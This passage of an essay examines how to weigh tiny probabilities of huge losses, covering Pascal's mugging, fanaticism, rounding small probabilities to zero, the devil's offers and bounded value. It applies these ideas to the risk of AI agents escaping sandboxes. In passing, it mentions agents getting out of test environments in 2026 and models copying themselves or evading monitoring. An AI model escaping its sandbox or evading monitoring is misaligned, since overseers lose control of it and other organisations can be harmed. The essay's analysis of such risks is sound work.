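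Much of the spending that reduces remote risks also reduces present ones. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures in their package are worth the cost even if they only make outbreaks like COVID-19 less likely. Similarly, a company that quickly notices when an agent leaves its sandbox reduces the chance of an escape and protects other organisations from break-ins like the one Hugging Face suffered in July 2026.

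The objection is stronger against spending that does nothing except reduce a very small risk. Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save a life from malaria. At that price, saving 8,000 lives would cost $40 million, while the government's value of life would justify spending $80 billion. A safeguard that removed a one-in-a-million risk for $1 billion would be a bargain by the government's standard but poor value compared with bed nets. Buying it might take money from malaria prevention if a charity with a fixed budget paid for it, but not if an AI company paid for it by buying fewer chips.

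## Is any probability too small to count?

Multiplying a small probability by a large loss usually gives sensible answers when the loss has a limit. If the loss has no limit, the calculation can justify giving up almost anything to avoid a nearly impossible outcome. Some philosophers accept this result, while others would treat very small probabilities as zero, which might mean ignoring a one-in-a-million chance of escape.

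### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), imagines a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless given five dollars. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger.

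The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky was considering a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis loses half its probability for each extra bit of information needed to describe it. A few symbols are enough to describe 3^^^^3, so the mugger loses very little credibility by making the threat enormous. Even if the probability had as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, the expected number of deaths would still be practically 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky worried that such threats could override every other consideration for an AI system that reasoned this way, and he had no solution.

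*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and an unarmed mugger. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to pay him back the next day. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger promises him 2,000 times what is in the wallet. Pascal sensibly replies that the larger promise is much less likely to be true.

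The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can produce any number of happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep the promise (a quadrillion is a million billion). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, which is more than the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet. If he had assigned a lower probability, the mugger could have made up for it by offering more days.

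One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that refusing to pay is just as likely to save people as to kill them, so the possibilities cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. When the stakes are this large, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities determines whether paying is better. Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if such possibilities always cancelled out exactly (*In Defence of Moderation*).

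Fanaticism is the view that a tiny enough chance of a large enough outcome can outweigh any certain good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it more exactly as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any certain good *v*, some value *V* is so large that an ε chance of *V* is better than *v* for sure. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no ceiling on value has to accept this, because ε × *V* is greater than *v* whenever *V* is greater than *v*/ε.

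Calculations about future generations can also make tiny probabilities matter. In Bostrom's conservative scenario, extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ (10 quadrillion) future lives. A 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of averting extinction, the same odds Pascal gave the mugger, therefore has the same expected value as saving one person for certain.

### Rounding down to zero

The idea of ignoring small probabilities is about 300 years old. In 1713, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version of what became the St. Petersburg game. In the modern version, a player flips a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible results adds $1 to the expected winnings (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the expected winnings are infinite, although three players in four win $4 or less.

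Bernoulli suggested in a 1714 letter that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777, the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, which would make the St. Petersburg game worth $13. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Buffon chose this threshold because a healthy man of 56 disregards the chance of dying in the next 24 hours, which mortality tables of the time put at about 1 in 10,000.

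The encyclopedia's objection is that people may ignore probabilities they shouldn't. Another problem with Buffon's example is that daily risks accumulate. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a day adds up to about 3.6 percent in a year and 31 percent in a decade, and a man of 56 who ignored that might neglect to make a will. By Buffon's standard, a company could also ignore the chance of core damage at any reactor that met the NRC's guideline of 1 in 10,000 a year.

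The philosopher Nicholas Smith defended a more flexible version in 2014. Nobody can calculate probabilities with infinite precision, so a rule of decision-making has to allow a margin of error. One such rule is to ignore outcomes with zero probability, and a margin around zero lets people also ignore outcomes with probabilities very close to it. Smith deliberately sets no fixed margin, because the right one may differ from one gamble to the next. His rule permits people to ignore such outcomes but doesn't require it, so someone who paid a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game would not be breaking it.

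Wilkinson replies that this argument would let people ignore every probability, however large. If rules need a margin of error, then so does the rule that lets people ignore probabilities below ε. They could then ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and so on.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, takes the stronger view that people should discount very small probabilities to zero, however much is at stake. Maximising expected value works well when a series of gambles is long enough for gains and losses to average out, but people live only once, and someone who keeps taking long shots will very probably end up poor. Wilkinson finds this argument plausible for choices about one's own life, but less so for moral choices, because many people make those and some of the long shots will succeed. The argument also gives an AI company little reason to ignore small probabilities,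 because at a million runs a day, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per run happens about once a day.

### A million runs at one in a million

Suppose a company carries out a million runs in a year, each with an independent one in a million chance of an escape. If the company assesses each run separately and ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000, it will ignore the risk from every run. But by the survival formula, the chance of at least one escape during the year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent.

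The mistake would also affect what the company buys. Suppose, with invented figures, that an escape would cost $10 billion and that a check costing $1 per run would halve the chance of an escape. The check saves $5,000 per run in expectation, but under the company's rule it is worth nothing. The company would therefore refuse to spend $1 million a year to lower the chance of an escape from 63 to 39 percent.

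An analyst can make the same mistake with a single run by dividing the escape into separate routes and dismissing each one as too unlikely to count. If there are 1,000 routes, each with a one in a million chance, the total chance of escape is about 1 in 1,000. Taken literally, a rule of dismissing small probabilities can exclude everything that might happen. For example, a shuffled pack of cards must end up in some order, but each possible order has a chance of only about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷.

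The obvious fix is to apply the rule to the whole series. As the encyclopedia notes, it would make little sense to ignore half a million one-in-a-million events. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this reasoning to seatbelts. The chance of dying on one 500-mile drive is only a few in a million, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so it makes sense to decide once to wear a seatbelt on every trip. Smith can do something similar by using a smaller margin for a gamble that belongs to a long series.

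But someone then has to decide where the series ends, and that choice can determine whether the risk is ignored. If an AI system has a 1 in a million chance of escaping each year and the company ignores any probability below 1 in 10,000, it can ignore the risk when planning for 10 years but not when planning for 200.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that the series should also include other people's choices, according to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. The risk of extinction is too high to fall below any reasonable threshold, but one person's chance of preventing extinction may be low enough to ignore. Kosonen therefore looks at what people can achieve together. In an example about AI safety, spending has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference. If 10 million donors shared the cost equally, each donation would account for about a one in a trillion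 chance. Donors who ignored chances that small would give nothing, even if they all thought the whole programme was worth paying for.

Including enough people can push almost any chance over a threshold if each person's chance is independent. If 8 billion people each faced a mugger with an independent 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of telling the truth, the chance that at least one mugger was telling the truth would be about 1 in 1.25 million. But the muggers' claims aren't independent, because they all depend on whether such magic exists, so meeting more muggers barely raises the chance that any of them is telling the truth.

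A million runs of an AI system are very dangerous if each run has an independent one in a million chance of going wrong. But if there is a one in a million chance that the system would ever escape, the total risk is still one in a million after a million runs. Before ignoring a small probability, a company needs to know which of these situations it is in.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes another repair, called tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores both extremes, up to a fixed probability, except to break ties. This solves the problem of the 1,000 routes, because the routes all lead to equally bad outcomes and so count together. It doesn't solve the problem of the million runs unless someone also treats the runs as one gamble.

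Any sharp threshold produces odd results near it. Suppose everyone alive would die in an escape, and a government ignores risks below 1 in 100,000. Lowering the risk from 1 in 99,000 to 1 in 101,000 saves about 1,600 lives in expectation, but the government would count it as saving about 81,000. Removing the remaining risk would save another 79,000 in expectation, but the government would count that as saving nobody. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) similarly objects that people who exclude unlikely possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same odds.

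A vague threshold would make the jump less abrupt, which Beckstead and Thomas mention as a possible defence. However, Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise method of ignoring small probabilities will either recommend some gambles that are just as fanatical or lead to circular preferences.

### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of valuing gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is worth ten times as many years but has a 0.1 percent lower chance of working, and then repeats the offer.

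| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

A reckless person thinks the last ticket is better than the first. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. A timid person refuses one of the trades, however many years the devil adds, to avoid a slightly lower chance of success. The remaining option is to say each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone with these preferences might pay for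 each trade, then pay again to get the original ticket back.

Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity can be hard to defend, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a rescue has a 10 percent chance of going ahead, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. It would plainly be better if, when it went ahead, it saved 10,000 lives 99 percent of the time and 999 the rest of the time. The change can be repeated, each time saving ten times as many people in the usual case and one fewer in the bad case. After 1,000 of these improvements, the rescue has a 9.9 percent chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves no one. For some set of numbers like these, a timid person has to say that the final rescue is no better than the first.

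Recklessness has problems too. If the prizes in the St. Petersburg game are years of happy life, a reckless person thinks the game is better than any prize it can pay, and so would give up any winnings to play again. A reckless person also prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. Nobody can be completely certain that infinite rewards are impossible, so Barrett argues that fanatics should spend their lives looking for slightly better odds of getting one.

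### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is the least bad option, partly because people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment Wilkinson cites, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. People who treat 1 percent as zero may also be wrong to dismiss much smaller chances.

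Another argument against rejecting fanaticism relies on uncertainty about things nobody can change. Suppose someone thinks a tiny chance of saving a huge number of lives is no better than saving one life for certain. This person is also unsure how much good exists in the rest of the universe, including in the distant past. If that uncertainty is wide enough, the long shot is more likely than the safe option to bring the total good to any given level. The long shot then stochastically dominates the safe option, and most decision theorists agree that this makes it better.

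Wilkinson illustrates the difficulty with the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation. Someone who was uncertain enough about how well people lived there would have to choose the long shot. But they would also know that, whatever years of archaeological research revealed, the long shot would then seem no better than the safe option. Wilkinson finds this inconsistency more absurd than fanaticism.

The argument applies to a one-in-a-million chance set against one certain life only if the uncertainty has a spread equivalent to about a million lives. Wilkinson admits that people may know enough about the ancient world to avoid the problem. But he cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough for the argument to cover chances down to one in a billion, and probably lower. If Tarsney is right, even people who reject fanaticism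 have a reason to count a one-in-a-million chance when the stakes are high enough.

When the probability is small enough, the same uncertainty has the opposite effect. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, an October 2025 post, describes how this uncertainty can outweigh a tiny chance of an extreme payoff, so that betting on the payoff is no longer clearly better and people may reasonably ignore it.

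### A ceiling on value

Putting an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be also avoids fanaticism, without ignoring any probabilities. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested this for money in 1728, when he wrote that a fortune beyond 10 or 20 million coins would give a sensible person no more pleasure.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the value of saving *N* lives is

u(N) = 1 − e^(−N/10¹⁰)

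This rises almost in proportion to *N* when *N* is small, levels off after tens of billions and never exceeds 1. The table shows how many lives saved for certain would be equally good.

| Gamble | With no ceiling | With the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million chance of saving 8 billion lives | 8,000 lives | 5,500 lives |
| One in a million chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives | 10 billion lives | 10,000 lives |
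| 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of saving 10¹⁸ lives | 100 lives | A millionth of a life |

The ceiling makes an offer like the mugger's practically worthless but still leaves a strong reason to care about a one-in-a-million chance of everyone dying. It also gives the right answer for a million separate runs, because it doesn't discard the risk of any of them.

The drawback is that very large numbers stop mattering. Someone using this formula would rather save 100 billion people for certain than have a 99.99 percent chance of saving any larger number. Beckstead and Thomas add that if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, total value would already be close to the ceiling, and this person would treat helping hundreds of millions of poor people as trivial. They find a limit on how bad things can get even less plausible, since another year of misery is just as bad however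 many came before it.

Wilkinson objects that a ceiling makes choices depend on scale. If saving one life for certain is better than a 90 percent chance of saving two, then saving a billion for certain should be better than a 90 percent chance of saving two billion. With a ceiling, the ranking can change as the numbers grow. This is a drawback, but it seems easier to accept than either giving the mugger the wallet or ignoring a million small risks that add up to a large one.

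### Is escape a Pascalian risk?

The simplest reply to the comparison between AI risk and Pascal's mugging is that published estimates of the risk are far from tiny. Expert surveys and individual forecasts often put the probability of an AI catastrophe at several percent or more. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* criticizes the occasional use of the term for any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post, objects more narrowly to applying it to any argument that combines low probabilities with huge stakes.

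Critics can accept that the overall risk is high and still object that one person can hardly change it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) moves the mugging to a pub, where a stranger asks for a pint of beer. The stranger has no magic powers and argues only from plausible facts about humanity's long future and a minute chance that everyday actions could affect it.

Donors face a more realistic version of this. Suppose a $1 billion programme lowers the risk of everyone dying by 1 in 100,000. A $100 share of it lowers that risk by one in a trillion, which saves 0.008 lives in expectation among people alive today. The same $100 spent on bed nets, at $5,000 per life, would save 0.02. On these figures, a donor needs to count future generations to prefer the AI programme, and the argument then does depend on a one in a trillion chance of an enormous benefit.

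Supporters of the programme can reply that small individual contributions are normal. One vote has perhaps a one-in-tens-of-millions chance of deciding a US presidential election, and few people think that makes voting fanatical. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a principle that rules out work on the long-term future without also ruling out voting, seatbelts and safer nuclear reactors.

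The objection is much weaker for a company or a government, which can affect the risk far more than one donor can. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping after release, its developer can remove that whole risk by not releasing it. A regulator with the power to block the model can do the same.

The other objection is that even a small probability needs evidence. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has argued that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* calls this kind of reasoning "the nontrivial probability gambit". A 1 percent chance is a substantial claim, and if it needed no support, anyone could assign it to a frightening story and conclude that the expected stakes are high.

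Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes between small probabilities that come from a known process and those that reflect someone's uncertainty about which model is true. For example, the chance that a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row is known to be about one in a million. But a one in a million chance that an AI system escapes may be only a guess. Changing the format of a survey question can change such guesses by a factor of hundreds of thousands, so it is reasonable to give them less weight.

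Giving a poorly supported estimate less weight doesn't have to mean ignoring it, because the estimate may also be too low. If the true chance of escape is equally likely to be one in a billion, one in a million or 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1 in 3,000. Critics could answer that this average comes almost entirely from the highest figure, so someone has to show that 1 in 1,000 is a serious possibility. Researchers have at least some relevant evidence about AI. Agents got out of their test environments in 2026, and researchers can test whether models can copy themselves or evade monitoring. Pascal has no comparable evidence about whether the mugger has magic powers.

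That evidence can't support a claim about a probability as small as one in a quadrillion. Kokotajlo thinks it would be naive to say that even a one in a quadrillion chance of preventing extinction should come before everything else. None of the methods for estimating escape risk could distinguish that chance from one a thousand times smaller, so the expected benefit could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and no one could tell.
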